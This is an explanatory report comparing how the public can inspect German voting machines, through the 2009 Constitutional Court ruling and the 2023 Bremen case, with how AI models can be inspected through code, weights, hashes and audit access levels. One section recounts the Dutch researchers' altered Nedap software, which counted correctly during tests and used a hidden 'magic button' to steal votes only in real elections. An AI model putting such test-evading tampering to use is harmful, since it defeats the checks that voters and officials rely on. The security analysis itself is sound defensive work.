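# Public inspection before use: German voting machines and frontier AI models

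## What can be inspected in a voting machine and in an AI model

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* held that where a state uses electronic voting machines, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of the election reliably and without special expert knowledge. People now ask what the public should be able to check in artificial intelligence (AI) models, which millions use but hardly anyone has examined internally. Any answer has to start with the parts of the two systems, because different parts determine how each one behaves.

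### How a voting machine works

A voting machine is a small computer built for one task. Programmers write its instructions as source code, which trained people can read. A program called a compiler then translates the source code into machine code, the string of numbers that a processor carries out. Engineers call this translation a build. Only the machine code is installed, so the voting machine in the polling station contains no code that a person could easily read.

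About two million Germans voted in the 2005 federal election on Nedap machines from the Netherlands, which the German Federal Constitutional Court described in detail. The program sat on two memory chips under a screwed-on cover, behind two of the manufacturer's seals. Voters used a keypad, covered with a sheet that imitated the official ballot paper, and a small display. The program wrote each vote to a removable cassette, which also recorded which key stood for which candidate. Local officials had prepared the cassette before election day with a separate device and an ordinary computer. A control unit on the officials' table counted each voter after they voted and kept the machine locked until the officials released it for the next person. When the polls closed, the program added up the stored votes and a built-in printer printed the totals.

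An observer in the room could compare the number of votes on the printout with the number of people who had voted, but could not see what happened inside the case between the key press and the printed total. If the program had moved every twentieth vote from one party to another, the two numbers would still have matched.

Even in a voting machine, the source code does not contain everything that matters. The list matching keys to candidates is data stored on the cassette, and somebody who swapped two entries would swap two candidates' votes without changing the program. But the list is short, and an official can check it by casting a test vote on each key and reading the printout.

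### How developers make and run a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes which word or part of a word (a "token") is likely to come next. A chatbot repeats that step until the answer is complete.

To make one, a developer collects training data, a huge body of text and other material, and writes training code that cuts the text into tokens and turns the tokens into numbers. The model is a fixed series of multiplications and additions on those numbers. The weights, often hundreds of billions of them, are mostly the numbers by which it multiplies. They start out random, and the first predictions are worthless. The training code feeds in a passage, looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes a loss, L = −log p. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.5 a loss of about 0.7. Then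 it nudges every weight w in the direction that would have made the loss smaller:

new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss as that weight changes, and η is a small step size. The code repeats this update for each passage in the training data, and no programmer chooses any single weight. Developers then train the model on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

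Inference code loads the model's weights, runs the user's text through the multiplications and picks the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. The company that offers the model usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that most users never see, before the user's text. It may also add filters, or tools such as web search.

The human-readable code behind an AI model can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, published in February 2026, fits the complete procedure for training and running a small GPT-type model into 200 lines of Python. Karpathy describes everything beyond that as a matter of efficiency. A frontier developer's code is far longer because it has to keep thousands of chips in use, but the core of the method is the same.

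### Three questions for an inspection

People who call for inspection may want to know whether the design is right, so that the program would count correctly or the model would behave as its developer describes. They may also want to know whether the inspected version is the one in use, or whether a particular result was right.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Even if a program is flawless, the machine in the polling station may run a different one. A faulty program can still produce a correct count if no vote triggers the fault.

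### Is the design right?

Here is a complete vote counter.

```
totals = {"Party A": 0, "Party B": 0}
for vote in votes:
    totals[vote] = totals[vote] + 1
print(totals)
```

The first line sets both totals to zero. The next two go through the stored votes and add one to the total of the party each vote names, and the last line prints the totals. Someone who has had this explained once knows what the program will do with any list of valid votes, including lists nobody has tried. A version that moved every twentieth vote to the other party would need extra lines, which a reader would find, but a tester who cast ten trial votes would not detect the change.

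The code of one American voting machine, the Diebold AccuVote TS, runs to more than 31,000 lines, according to Ka-Ping Yee's *Extending prerendered-interface voting software to support accessibility and other ballot features* (2007). Yee wrote a 460-line replacement for the part that deals with the voter, called Pvote, specifically so that people could review it. Five computer scientists spent up to three days reviewing the code and found two of the three bugs Yee had hidden in it. They knew that at least one bug lay within a particular stretch of 100 lines, which made the search easier, according to David Wagner, who ran the exercise with Yee and whose account appears in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013). The organisers had picked a bug that would go undetected in the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast at least one vote for every candidate and check the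 totals.

Reading the code can answer questions about the design of a very short program, but experts begin to miss things after a few hundred lines. Citizens without training are even less able to check code this way, which is one reason the German Federal Constitutional Court thought publishing source code would contribute little to the checking it had in mind.

Now the inference code of a language model, with the arithmetic folded into one command:

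```
text = system_prompt + question
while not finished(text):
    probabilities = run_model(weights, text)
    text = text + choose(probabilities)
print(text)
```

This loop is complete, and a reader can follow it as easily as the vote counter, but no line in it shows how the model will respond when a user asks which party to vote for. Including the code for `run_model` would add some pages of multiplication and still not show this. Replacing the weights file with another of the same shape could change the model's behaviour entirely without changing a line of the code. In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain in legal terms for policymakers that even if all the source code is public, including the training scripts, it does not fully define or predict how an AI system behaves, because that depends largely on the weights.

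Yee points out that when a process turns an input into an output, reviewers can examine the output, or they can examine the input and the process instead. With ordinary software, they nearly always read the source code and trust the compiler. This works well because source code is much simpler than the compiled program, and the compiler is a general tool that many others use and test. For a language model, the input is the training data, the process is the training code and the output is the weights. Examining the input and the process works far less well here, because no person could read the training data of a frontier model in a lifetime, and someone who had read it would still need to run the training to learn which weights it produces.

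The training data are still useful. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) give the example of some chatbots' frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text. Outsiders who have only the weights can guess at such a cause but cannot trace it. They point out that training compresses the data and loses information, so nobody can reliably reconstruct the text from the weights.

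The remaining ways to examine a model's design are to test it on many inputs or to study its weights and calculations with specialised methods. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, but a model accepts any text.

### Is the inspected version the one in use?

The basic tool here is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. The output is just as long for a file of many gigabytes. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so files with the same hash can be treated as identical.

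A matching hash shows that a file is identical to the one used to compute the reference hash, but not that the original file was trustworthy, as the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) explains in *What is hash validation and why should election officials care?* The EAC also advises officials to compute the hash with an independent tool. Nedap's machines could display two checksums, which are simpler than hashes, but the voting software itself computed them. One of the complainants in the German case argued that a manipulated program could simply print the expected values. In *Signed Hash Validation*, the American manufacturer VotingWorks describes a newer method in which the machine signs its system hash with a key from a security chip and displays the result as a QR code that anyone can scan. This shifts part of the trust from the voting program to the chip and the company that certified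 it.

A hash can show that two copies of a compiled program match, but linking the program to its source code takes more work. In the United States a test laboratory does this through a "trusted build", which the EAC explains in *What is a trusted build and why is it used?* The laboratory reviews the manufacturer's source code, wipes a computer, compiles the reviewed code on it, installs the program on the voting hardware and records a hash of each file. Election officials can later compare their machines with that record, but they have to trust that the laboratory compiled the program from the reviewed code.

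Reproducible builds remove the need for that. Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different files because the build may record the time or where the files were stored on the computer. *They don't care about this* (2026) lists both among the usual obstacles to reproducibility. A single different timestamp changes the hash. *Reproducible Builds* (2021) defines a build process as reproducible if every build from the same source code and tools gives a bit-for-bit identical file, whatever computer it runs on. Strangers can then compile the published code separately and compare their hashes with that of the program people receive, as *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes for one version of the Linux operating system. Users who cannot read code also benefit, provided that the people who compile it are independent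 of each other. A corrupt compiler could still give all of them the same corrupt program.

A laboratory that tests a model can record the hash of its weights file. But someone who uses the model over the internet sees only its answers, so they cannot check the file against that hash. The model's behaviour also depends on the inference code and the system prompt, and the hash of the weights would stay the same if either changed.

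The equivalent of a reproducible build would be to repeat the training and get the same weights. For a frontier model, this is very expensive. The weights also tend not to match exactly, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding errors.

### Was this particular result right?

The votes people cast determine the correct result of an election. If voters marked a paper ballot, or checked a printed record of their choice before it dropped into a box, others can count the paper and compare it with the machine's total without knowing anything about the software. Computer scientists call a voting system software-independent when an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the result.

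However, a paper record can expose a wrongly recorded vote only if it is made when the vote is cast. Officials could print the votes stored on a Nedap cassette as ballot papers and count them by hand. Because these papers were copies of the electronic record, the hand count could expose an error in adding up the votes, but not a vote that the program had recorded wrongly.

Some answers from a language model allow the same kind of outside check. A user can run code that the model has written or look up a statute that it cites. But there is usually no separate record of the right answer for advice about a symptom or a ranking of job applicants. A fault may also show only across many answers. If a model recommends one company's products slightly more often than their quality warrants, each recommendation is defensible on its own, and each user sees only the recommendations they receive.

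### Levels of access and openness

How much an inspector can learn about an AI model depends on what the developer shares. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) set out the terms that most later work uses for describing this access.

| Level of access | What the inspector gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send the model inputs and study the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also sees some of the inner workings, for instance the probabilities behind each token |
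| White-box | Also has the weights and all intermediate calculations, and can train the model further |
| Outside-the-box | Has material about how the model came to be, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that each of the top three levels includes the one above it, while outside-the-box access is separate. An auditor may therefore have a model's weights without knowing what went into them. The labels are also not fully settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies custom further training as outside-the-box access, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as part of white-box access, though typically not the training data. A company that says auditors had "white-box access" should therefore specify what that access included.

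Developers can also give inspectors "de facto white-box" access, an intermediate arrangement in which inspectors run whatever analysis they like through an interface but cannot copy the weights. This addresses developers' main worry, which is theft. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability, and report that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access. They treat the time allowed and the information supplied separately from the depth of access, since an evaluator can have generous access to a model but only a few days to use it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit.

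These levels describe what an inspector sees, while a model's openness determines who may inspect it. Anyone with the hardware and the skill gets roughly white-box access to an open-weight model, but usually not its training data. *Instella* (2025) notes that without it, outsiders cannot reproduce the model and have difficulty finding out whether test questions leaked into the training text and inflated its scores. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a current example, released with its datasets, code and major intermediate versions of the weights, though anyone who downloads the final models must first accept an acceptable use policy.

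Developers can also publish some parts of an AI system and withhold others. Nobel and colleagues report that Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude models but not the weights.

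## The German judgment of 2009 on Nedap voting machines

In the 2005 election, two million Germans in Brandenburg, Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia, Rhineland-Palatinate and Saxony-Anhalt voted on Nedap machines. They could inspect almost none of the machines' parts, and their votes existed only in electronic storage. Government experts had tested samples, but the Federal Ministry of the Interior would not release their reports. Two voters challenged the election, and in March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that using these machines had violated the Basic Law, Germany's constitution.

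### How experts approved the machines

Germany had allowed mechanical vote counters since the 1960s, but they were expensive, saved little time and were never widely used. In 1997 Nedap applied to the Ministry for type approval of an electronic machine. Type approval is official permission for a machine design, given after experts have tested a sample. The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national institute for measurement, tested Nedap's machine and reported favourably in September 1998. A trial in Cologne also went well. In April 1999 the Ministry extended its voting machine ordinance to cover computers, in time for the European election that June.

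Towns decided for themselves whether to buy the machines. NDI, an American organisation that supports democratic elections abroad, reports in *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany* that voters found the machines easy to use and that administrators needed fewer polling stations and staff.

The ordinance divided the checking among several bodies. The PTB compared the sample with technical guidelines on matters such as displaying candidates, storing votes and making backups. The Ministry then approved the type and separately authorised its use in an election. The manufacturer supplied each machine with a declaration that it was identical in construction to the approved sample. Before the election, the manufacturer or the local authority checked that the machine worked, and polling officials made sure that its counters stood at zero before voting began.

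The PTB therefore tested the design. To check whether a particular polling station had the tested program, officials relied largely on the manufacturer's declaration and on checksums that the machine itself displayed. One complainant objected that the government did not authenticate the software on individual machines.

The Ministry authorised the machines for the 2005 election on 15 August of that year. It refused to publish the documents Nedap had supplied for the tests or the PTB's reports, because they contained company secrets. It later argued that type approval and expert examination replaced public monitoring in this respect. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, rules first on objections to its own election, and it rejected the objections to the machines in December 2006. It reasoned that with modern technology people may presume a system works if it has been examined beforehand in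 a special procedure. This view was common at the time. In *Verifiability in Electronic Voting*, Buchmann and Volkamer recall that certification used to be the only condition for using voting computers in government elections, although everyone accepted that the machines were black boxes.

### What the Dutch analysis showed

While the German objections were pending, a Dutch campaign group called "We do not trust voting computers" obtained three Nedap ES3B machines, the model on which 90 percent of Dutch votes were cast. One municipality lent the group a machine in August 2006, and another sold it two more. Gonggrijp, Hengeveld and colleagues (2006) published their findings that October in *Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer*, after about a month's work without the source code or the manufacturer's consent. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld (2007) then published a revised version, *Studying the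 Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer*.

The group copied the machine code from the two memory chips and worked out what it did. They had claimed that the machine could play chess, and an executive at Nedap's partner company had written that he would like to see this demonstrated, so they installed a chess program. They reported that it played by the rules, but not very well. The machine's lock was a type sold for copiers and office furniture. All 8,000 Dutch machines used the same key, and the group bought a hundred copies for under two euros each.

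They then altered Nedap's own software to steal votes. Whenever somebody voted, the altered program drew a random number between 0 and 100. If the number was below a preset percentage, the program held the vote back in a separate memory instead of writing it to the cassette. When officials closed the election, the program checked whether enough people had voted for this to be a real election and not a test. In a test it wrote the held-back votes to the cassette correctly. In a real election it gave them to another party, which it found by searching the list for a name. The Dutch interior ministry had argued that fraud during production would make no sense because nobody knew the candidate lists that early, but the search made it unnecessary to know the lists in advance.

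The total number of votes stayed correct, so comparing it with the number of voters would not have revealed the theft. More careful testing would not necessarily have helped either. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld discuss parallel testing, in which officials pull machines at random on election morning and run a realistic mock election on them with known votes. An attacker could get around this with a "magic button". The program would steal votes only if a voter had first pressed a particular unused key that day, and the testers would not know which one. In a small town with ten polling stations, ten accomplices would be enough.

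A specialist could still have detected the altered program by removing the chips and comparing their contents with a genuine copy. The attack also required physical access to the machines, and the researchers did not show that anyone had carried it out. The Dutch machines had no seals at the time, while the German ones had two on the program chips. A study for the Dutch government found that people could bypass the seals later added to the Dutch machines.

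The ES3B had nevertheless met every Dutch legal requirement. According to Gonggrijp and Hengeveld, the rules covered button size, damp and power cuts in detail but did not deal with deliberate attacks at all. Experts can competently test a sample against such rules and still miss the most serious danger.

The researchers also found that the machine leaked information by radio. Displaying an accented letter lowered the screen's refresh rate from 72 to 58 times a second, a change that someone with a cheap receiver could hear several metres away. One large Dutch party, the CDA, had an accent in its full name, so the signal could reveal a vote for it. The leak threatened the secrecy of the vote rather than the accuracy of the count, yet Pieters, a computer scientist at the University of Twente, identifies radiation as the crucial issue in the Dutch decision to abandon voting machines.

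In the German case, the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers that had taken part in the study, argued that the results applied fully to the German models. It told the Court that a person with a little technical knowledge and brief training could swap a storage chip in under five minutes. The Ministry replied that the club gave too much weight to technical security and that ballot boxes and postal votes could in theory be manipulated too. The Court did not settle this dispute or decide whether the Nedap machines met Germany's technical guidelines, because it found them unconstitutional for a reason that would apply even to a well-secured machine of the same kind.

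### From the constitution to the polling station

Article 38 of the Basic Law requires federal elections to be general, direct, free, equal and secret, but does not explicitly require them to be public. The Federal Constitutional Court derived that requirement from Article 38 together with Article 20, which sets out the basic form of the German state, and based it on the principles of democracy, the republic and the rule of law.

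The argument from democracy begins with elections, in which the people of a parliamentary system transfer power to the representatives through whom they govern. The authority of parliament, and of the government and officials who depend on it, comes from that vote. People must therefore be able to check the election, so that they can rule out or correct manipulation and refute unfounded suspicions. The judges accepted that lawmakers and the government have a duty to run elections properly, but held that voters must also be able to convince themselves that the transfer of power was lawful.

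The court also reasoned that elections in a republic are the common concern of all citizens, so monitoring them must be a task for citizens too. If only specialists could check an election, most citizens would be unable to perform that task. Every citizen must therefore be able to follow and understand the central steps of the election without special technical knowledge.

Under the rule of law, the exercise of state power should also be transparent and open to control. This requires that citizens be able to see what state bodies, including election authorities, are doing.

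The judges concluded from these principles that all essential steps of an election must be open to public examination unless other constitutional interests justify an exception. When an election uses electronic machines, the public must therefore be able to check these steps reliably without special knowledge. This report calls that requirement public examinability.

### Why software errors are worse

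The judges acknowledged that with paper ballots counted by hand, voters repeatedly spoil ballots by accident and officials miscount or misread them. But they were concerned that software errors are harder to see and can spread much further.

An electronic voting machine records votes and calculates the result in a process that nobody can examine from outside and that people without computing knowledge cannot examine at all, so errors in the program are hard to notice. Tampering with one machine can affect every vote cast on it, and a fault in a shared program can affect every machine that runs it. The Federal Constitutional Court considered fraud with paper ballots and public counting almost impossible, or possible only with great effort and a very high risk of discovery, which deters people from trying.

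Someone who wanted to move one vote in fifty from one party to another would need helpers to alter or swap paper ballots in many polling stations while other officials and perhaps observers watched. With voting machines, an employee of the manufacturer could do it by changing the software once.

The Ministry argued that the local organisation of elections limited this danger, because each town stored its own machines and an attacker would have to learn how to get at them. This is a fair point about break-ins, but it does not address a fault or a deliberate change in the program before the machines reach the towns. The judges based their argument on how the two ways of counting work, and gave no figures for how often either kind of fraud occurs.

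### The requirement in five parts

The judgment can be set out as answers to five questions.

1. What must people be able to check? The essential steps, above all the casting of votes and the ascertainment of the result. Voters must be able to tell whether the machine has recorded their votes truthfully, as the basis for the count or at least for a later recount. People must also be able to check how the votes are assigned to the parties and added up. The requirement does not cover every preparatory task of election officials, and voters still mark their choice in secret.

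2. Who must be able to check it? The voters themselves, without detailed knowledge of computers, and equally the election authorities and interested citizens. A message on a screen confirming the vote is not enough, because the voter would then have to trust the machine that displays it.

3. At what stage? During the election, when the voter's choice is recorded, and afterwards when the votes are counted or recounted. Examining a machine before the election does not meet this requirement.

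4. Can official approval replace the check? No. The authorities may test samples, or even the very machines that voters will use, but this cannot make up for restrictions on what citizens can check. In the Court's view, checking produces the necessary trust only if citizens can reliably follow the election themselves. Secure storage, criminal penalties and comparison with an approved sample cannot compensate for a lack of public checking either, even in combination.

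5. Which exceptions are allowed? Parliament may restrict public checking to a limited degree for the sake of other constitutional interests. Postal voting is the example. Nobody can observe how a postal ballot is marked and cast, but it allows people to vote who otherwise could not, and so serves the principle that elections are general.

The Federal Constitutional Court found no comparable interest in favour of the Nedap machines. Preventing accidental errors was a legitimate aim, but it did not justify giving up verification, because a machine that also produced an independent record could prevent them too. The court also rejected the Bundestag's view that the secrecy of elections conflicted with their public nature, because secrecy protects the marking of the ballot and does not require hiding how votes are recorded and counted afterwards.

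The court also gave little weight to speed. The constitution does not require a result shortly after the polls close, and officials counting by hand usually had a preliminary result within hours. In *Zulässigkeit des Einsatzes von Wahlcomputern* (roughly, "The permissibility of voting computers"), a legal commentary on the ruling, Mähner (2009) notes that the preliminary result in 2005 came out at 1.35 the next morning. Mähner adds that saving money is not in itself a constitutional interest.

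### What the Court said about source code and test reports

One complainant argued that because outsiders could not examine the machines, publishing the PTB's reports and the source code was the only way to judge the integrity of the election. The court accepted the complainants' main point, but on other grounds.

The Federal Constitutional Court wrote that publishing test reports or construction details, expressly including source code, makes no "major contribution" to the level of checking that the constitution requires. It said the same about letting interested members of the public take part in the testing or approval of machines. The German text uses *entscheidend*, "decisively", where the official translation has "major", so publication may help, but not decisively.

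The judges gave two reasons. First, only interested specialists can assess technical tests and approval procedures. Second, these procedures take place long before anyone votes, so public involvement at that stage would need other safeguards to provide reliable monitoring of the election.

The Dutch analysis illustrates both reasons, although the Court did not use it for this purpose. Gonggrijp's group of specialists managed to understand the machine without the source code, but they needed a disassembler, circuit diagrams and weeks of work. Even if Nedap had published all the source code, voters in Cologne could not have told whether the two chips in their voting machine contained that program or an altered one.

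Reproducible builds and independently computed hashes might weaken the second reason, because experts could use them to check on election day that the program on each machine was built from the published code. The first reason would remain, because most citizens would still depend on those experts.

The Court expressly left open whether the Ministry had acted unlawfully by withholding the reports and the code, adding only that such an error would carry no particular weight beside the one it had found. It also did not rule on the Bundestag's decision that Nedap's business secrets outweighed the public's interest in seeing the code.

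### The designs it accepted

The Court objected that the votes were stored only electronically. A recount would again take place inside a machine and start from records that nobody could verify. Germany could still use voting machines if they also recorded the votes in some other way that people could check, and the judges named three ways of doing this.

One is a machine that prints the vote on paper. The voter looks at the paper before casting the final vote, and officials collect the papers for later checks. Another is a digital pen that records the voter's mark electronically as the voter makes it on an ordinary paper ballot. The third is a scanner that reads the paper ballot after the voter fills it in.

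In each of these designs, the voter has seen the paper that a recount would use. A citizen has to understand how the election works, but not how the machine works. This comes close to software independence, though the judges did not use the term.

The Federal Constitutional Court was certain only about these cases. It left open whether other technical means could let voters base their trust on their own checks, so people still argue about cryptographic proofs. It also did not say how many paper records officials must count, or when. The question of how much citizens must be able to check when officials use closed counting software came up again in Bremen in 2023.

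The legislature has wide latitude in choosing the method, so the judges upheld the provision in the Federal Electoral Act that permits voting machines. They struck down the Ministry's ordinance because it did not ensure that officials would approve only machines whose results citizens could check. They declined to read such a condition into the ordinance, partly because it did not indicate what the checks should look like.

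In *Voting machines*, the Federal Returning Officer, who oversees Germany's national elections, states that the judgment does not ban voting computers in principle. In practice, the judgment ended their use. NDI reports no later moves to adopt machines that would meet the standard.

### Why the 2005 result stood

The complainants wanted new elections in the constituencies that had used the machines. The Federal Constitutional Court refused, although it had found the machines unconstitutional.

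The court distinguished two errors. The Ministry had approved the machines without a valid legal basis, but this did not in itself change how anyone's vote was counted. The machines had also lacked any effective means of verification. Even if this second error could have affected the distribution of seats, the judges held that a court should interfere with an elected parliament no more than the error demands. They had no indication that any machine had malfunctioned or been manipulated, so they considered the possible effect on parliament marginal at most. People had elected this Bundestag trusting that the ordinance was constitutional, and the authorities had broken the constitution unintentionally, at a time when the law was unclear. The judges concluded that the interest in keeping the elected parliament outweighed the error.

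One complainant had anticipated this reasoning. He argued that voters should not have to prove that the machines had changed the result, since the lack of public checking had left them unable to prove it. This objection is strong because, if a machine leaves no independent record of the votes, the absence of signs of fraud is weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be after a paper election. Investigators could still have examined the chips, and the Court heard an expert on how far such an examination could uncover manipulation. But the group in the Netherlands had described software that would make it hard to establish afterwards whether fraud had occurred and who had benefited.

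The Court's decision to let the 2005 result stand is easier to defend as a judgment about remedies. The Court weighed the certain disruption of annulling part of the election against an uncertain effect on a few seats, and it did not find that the count had been correct.

### Criticism of the lay-person standard

Before the judgment, the Ministry had argued that requiring everyone to be able to verify an election down to its technical details would extend public monitoring too far. It saw public monitoring as one safeguard among several, alongside expert testing, secure storage and local organisation.

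The judges answered part of this objection by limiting the standard to essential steps, so a voter does not have to understand how a scanner detects a cross. They rejected the rest because safeguards run by officials and manufacturers give citizens more reasons to trust others but no way to check for themselves. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld offer a practical reason for the same conclusion. A voting machine would be harder to attack if it used the kind of protected chips that stop outsiders from installing software on mobile phones. But those chips could also prevent independent inspectors from finding out which program the machine was running, which would leave voters more dependent on the manufacturer.

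The standard looks inconsistent because the Court allows postal voting, even though the Bundestag had pointed out that public scrutiny of postal votes is heavily restricted. The legal justification is that postal voting serves another constitutional principle and the Nedap machines did not. That explains why Parliament may accept the risk, but postal voting is still hard to check, so the standard does not rank voting methods purely by how safe they are.

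Several critics doubted the paper record. The Ministry argued that the record could not restore trust in the machine that produced it. Langer, Schmidt and Volkamer (2009) agree in *Verifizierbarkeit elektronischer Wahlen* ("Verifiability of electronic elections") that a manipulated machine can also print a manipulated record. Volkamer was one of the two experts who testified before the Court.

A voter who reads the printed paper can notice if the machine has printed the wrong party. If the machine prints the right party but stores the wrong one, only a count of the papers reveals the difference. A printed record therefore protects an election only if enough voters read their papers and officials count enough of them.

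Mähner prefers scanners because voters fill in the ballot themselves and the original remains available. Nobody can be certain that the scanner has read a particular ballot correctly, but people can recount the ballots by hand. Mähner suggests using the scanners for a quick provisional result on election night and counting by hand during the following week. The same helpers could then count several ballot boxes, so an election would need fewer helpers than the roughly 630,000 who worked at the 2009 federal election.

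The most far-reaching technical objection concerns the phrase "without special expert knowledge". Langer and colleagues conclude that verification that requires nothing of the voter is hardly achievable. They found a cryptographic system by Andrew Neff promising but too dependent on expertise. They also looked at ThreeBallot, a paper system by the cryptographer Ron Rivest that uses no cryptography.

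In ThreeBallot, each candidate has a row with three columns. Voters mark two columns in the row of the candidate they want and one column in every other row. They separate the three columns and cast them all, but keep a copy of one. Each column has its own number, which voters can look up later to check that the column they copied was included. Every candidate receives at least one mark from each voter, so officials subtract the number of voters from each total. If 100 people vote and candidate A has 160 marks while candidate B has 140, A received 60 votes and B received 40.

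Anyone can follow this arithmetic, but voters have to mark candidates they oppose, and Langer and colleagues expect many to find that confusing. They also warn that adding verification makes voting systems more complex and therefore more prone to error.

One reply is that a scanner with a hand count already meets the standard and requires no more of voters than an ordinary paper election. The objection is strongest against systems that try to do without a hand count, or to give each voter evidence that their own vote reached the final total. Traditional paper voting does not provide that evidence either. Voters cannot trace their ballots once they are in the box, so they rely on having watched the box and the count, or on the fact that others could watch.

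Legal and technical writers also found the standard vague. *Öffentlichkeit vs. Verifizierbarkeit* ("Publicity versus verifiability") describes lawyers calling for elections to be public and computer scientists answering with the different concept of verifiability. Langer and colleagues point out that a system may let voters check only that their vote was included, or also that it was counted as intended. It may let the public only repeat the count, or also confirm that only eligible people voted. The judgment does not specify how strong the verification must be. In the case note *Unconstitutional use of electronic voting machines*, Opitz-Talidou (2009) observes that the Court did not discuss how people could come to trust complex computer procedures, and regards printed ballots as only one possible solution.

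The vagueness was partly deliberate, because the judges saw the choice of method as a matter for Parliament. But it left engineers without a clear standard to design for. An election authority that counts paper ballots by hand can be confident of complying, while the developer of any other system would have to build it and then persuade a court that ordinary voters can check it.

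## Bremen 2023: a citizen checks a count made with closed software

The 2009 judgment did not rule out paper ballots that a computer counts afterwards. The state of Bremen counts the votes in its parliamentary elections this way, using a commercial program whose source code even the election office does not have. After the election of 14 May 2023, a voter compared the official result with the data behind it and found that they did not match. He asked the courts to declare the election invalid. The state's constitutional court, the Staatsgerichtshof Bremen, heard the case in July 2024 and unanimously rejected his complaint in August, in its *Urteil vom 5. Juli 2024 (St 8/23)* (2024).

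### How Bremen counts its votes

About 468,000 people could vote in the election (Probst 2023, *Die Bürgerschaftswahl in Bremen vom 14. Mai 2023*). Each voter has five votes and may give them all to one candidate or party list, or spread them over several. Counting such ballots takes days, so officials bring them to central halls. In 2019 the halls were an old post office in Bremen and an ice stadium in Bremerhaven, according to Staatsgerichtshof Bremen's *Urteil vom 13. August 2020 (St 3/19)* (2020), a ruling in an earlier case about the same counting method.

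Teams of at least three people number each ballot and enter it into a computer under that number. One person reads the votes aloud, another types them in, and a third watches to check the entry. The screen shows a running total for the polling district. Before closing a district, officials compare five randomly chosen ballots with their electronic entries. They also print a list of all the entries and can export the data to a spreadsheet to add up the votes again without the counting program. Anyone may come in and watch the count.

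Unlike the Nedap machines, this method leaves a ballot that the voter marked by hand, and officials can recount it.

### What the election office knew about the program

The program was version 2.29.1 of IVU.elect, made by elect iT. The state returning officer, who runs Bremen's elections, held a test count in March 2023 and approved the program on 5 May, nine days before the vote. He told the Staatsgerichtshof Bremen that his staff had installed it on computers without an internet connection and tested it with about 5,000 ballots.

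He also said that his office did not have the source code and could not check the program's certification. Nobody had compared hashes to see whether the installed program was the certified one. The office relied on a contract that required the manufacturer to supply the certified version. In this respect Bremen's officials checked less than officials in 2005, who at least had the checksums that the Nedap machines displayed.

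The 5,000 test ballots were good evidence against ordinary addition errors but weaker evidence against fraud, because a program can be altered to count correctly whenever it detects a test, as the Dutch one was.

### How the voter found the missing votes

In June 2023 the voter asked for the ballot file, and the returning officer gave it to him. It listed the votes on every recorded ballot and whether the ballot was valid, with remarks on the ballots that officials had to rule on. The office had removed the ballot and district numbers. The voter added up the votes and found that his totals differed from the official final result.

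The returning officer traced the difference to five districts where staff had entered ballots late or corrected them. The official result had left out 354 valid votes.

The teams at the tables used a recording program, which passed the votes to an election management program. The courts refer to a transfer error between the two programs, but the decision by the Wahlprüfungsgericht Bremen (2023), the election review court that first heard the case, lists three different causes.

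| Districts | Ballots affected | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three districts | 138 | Staff restarted the management program because of a memory problem while colleagues were entering ballots. 103 ballots were missing afterwards and 35 appeared twice. |
| One postal voting district | 2 | Counting teams made typing errors, and a manual correction of them failed to reach the management program. |
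| One district | 2 | The recording program let officials close the district before they had ruled on two ballots. |

The restart on 22 May, eight days after the election, briefly disabled the controls on the transfer. The test count in March could not have revealed it. Observers at the tables would not have noticed it, because the running totals they saw came from the recording program. An expert with the source code might have found that the program let officials close a district too early, and perhaps that a restart could disable the controls, but could not have learned from the code that somebody had restarted the program on 22 May. The voter noticed the loss by adding up a list, without knowing anything about the program.

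The Wahlprüfungsgericht Bremen, which consists of two professional judges and five members of the state parliament, rejected his objection in November 2023. The missing votes would not have changed how the seats were distributed or who won them, and the court had no power to correct the official figures. It also saw the discovery as evidence that the system was transparent enough, since the voter's comparison had led to an explanation. That is true of this case, but the office had already declared the result final, and it found the error only because one citizen had asked for the file and done the calculations.

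### Why the court did not require open source code

The voter appealed to the Staatsgerichtshof Bremen. Its judges applied the 2009 requirement and accepted that counting by computer carries a higher risk of manipulation than counting by hand. The authorities must make up for this with stronger safeguards and more openness. The judges saw no added risk at the counting tables. They thought observers could check even more there than in a polling station, because the counts of several districts could be sampled in one place. The added duties therefore applied before and after the election.

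The judges accepted the official approval, the tests and the isolated computers as sufficient safeguards before the count. They simply followed the Federal Constitutional Court's view that publishing the source code would not contribute decisively to public checking. They recorded the returning officer's statement about the missing hash comparison but did not discuss it in their reasons.

For checks after the election, they relied on the ballot file. If the program moved votes between districts, each party's total would stay the same, and only the totals determine the seats. If it changed a party's total, anyone could discover this by adding up the votes in the file, even without district numbers, as the voter had shown.

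The judges considered this a new form of public control that goes well beyond what citizens can do after a hand count. People can get the file without having to suspect an error or go to court. The judges accepted the program's secrecy, but they also obliged authorities that count by computer to release the data to the public.

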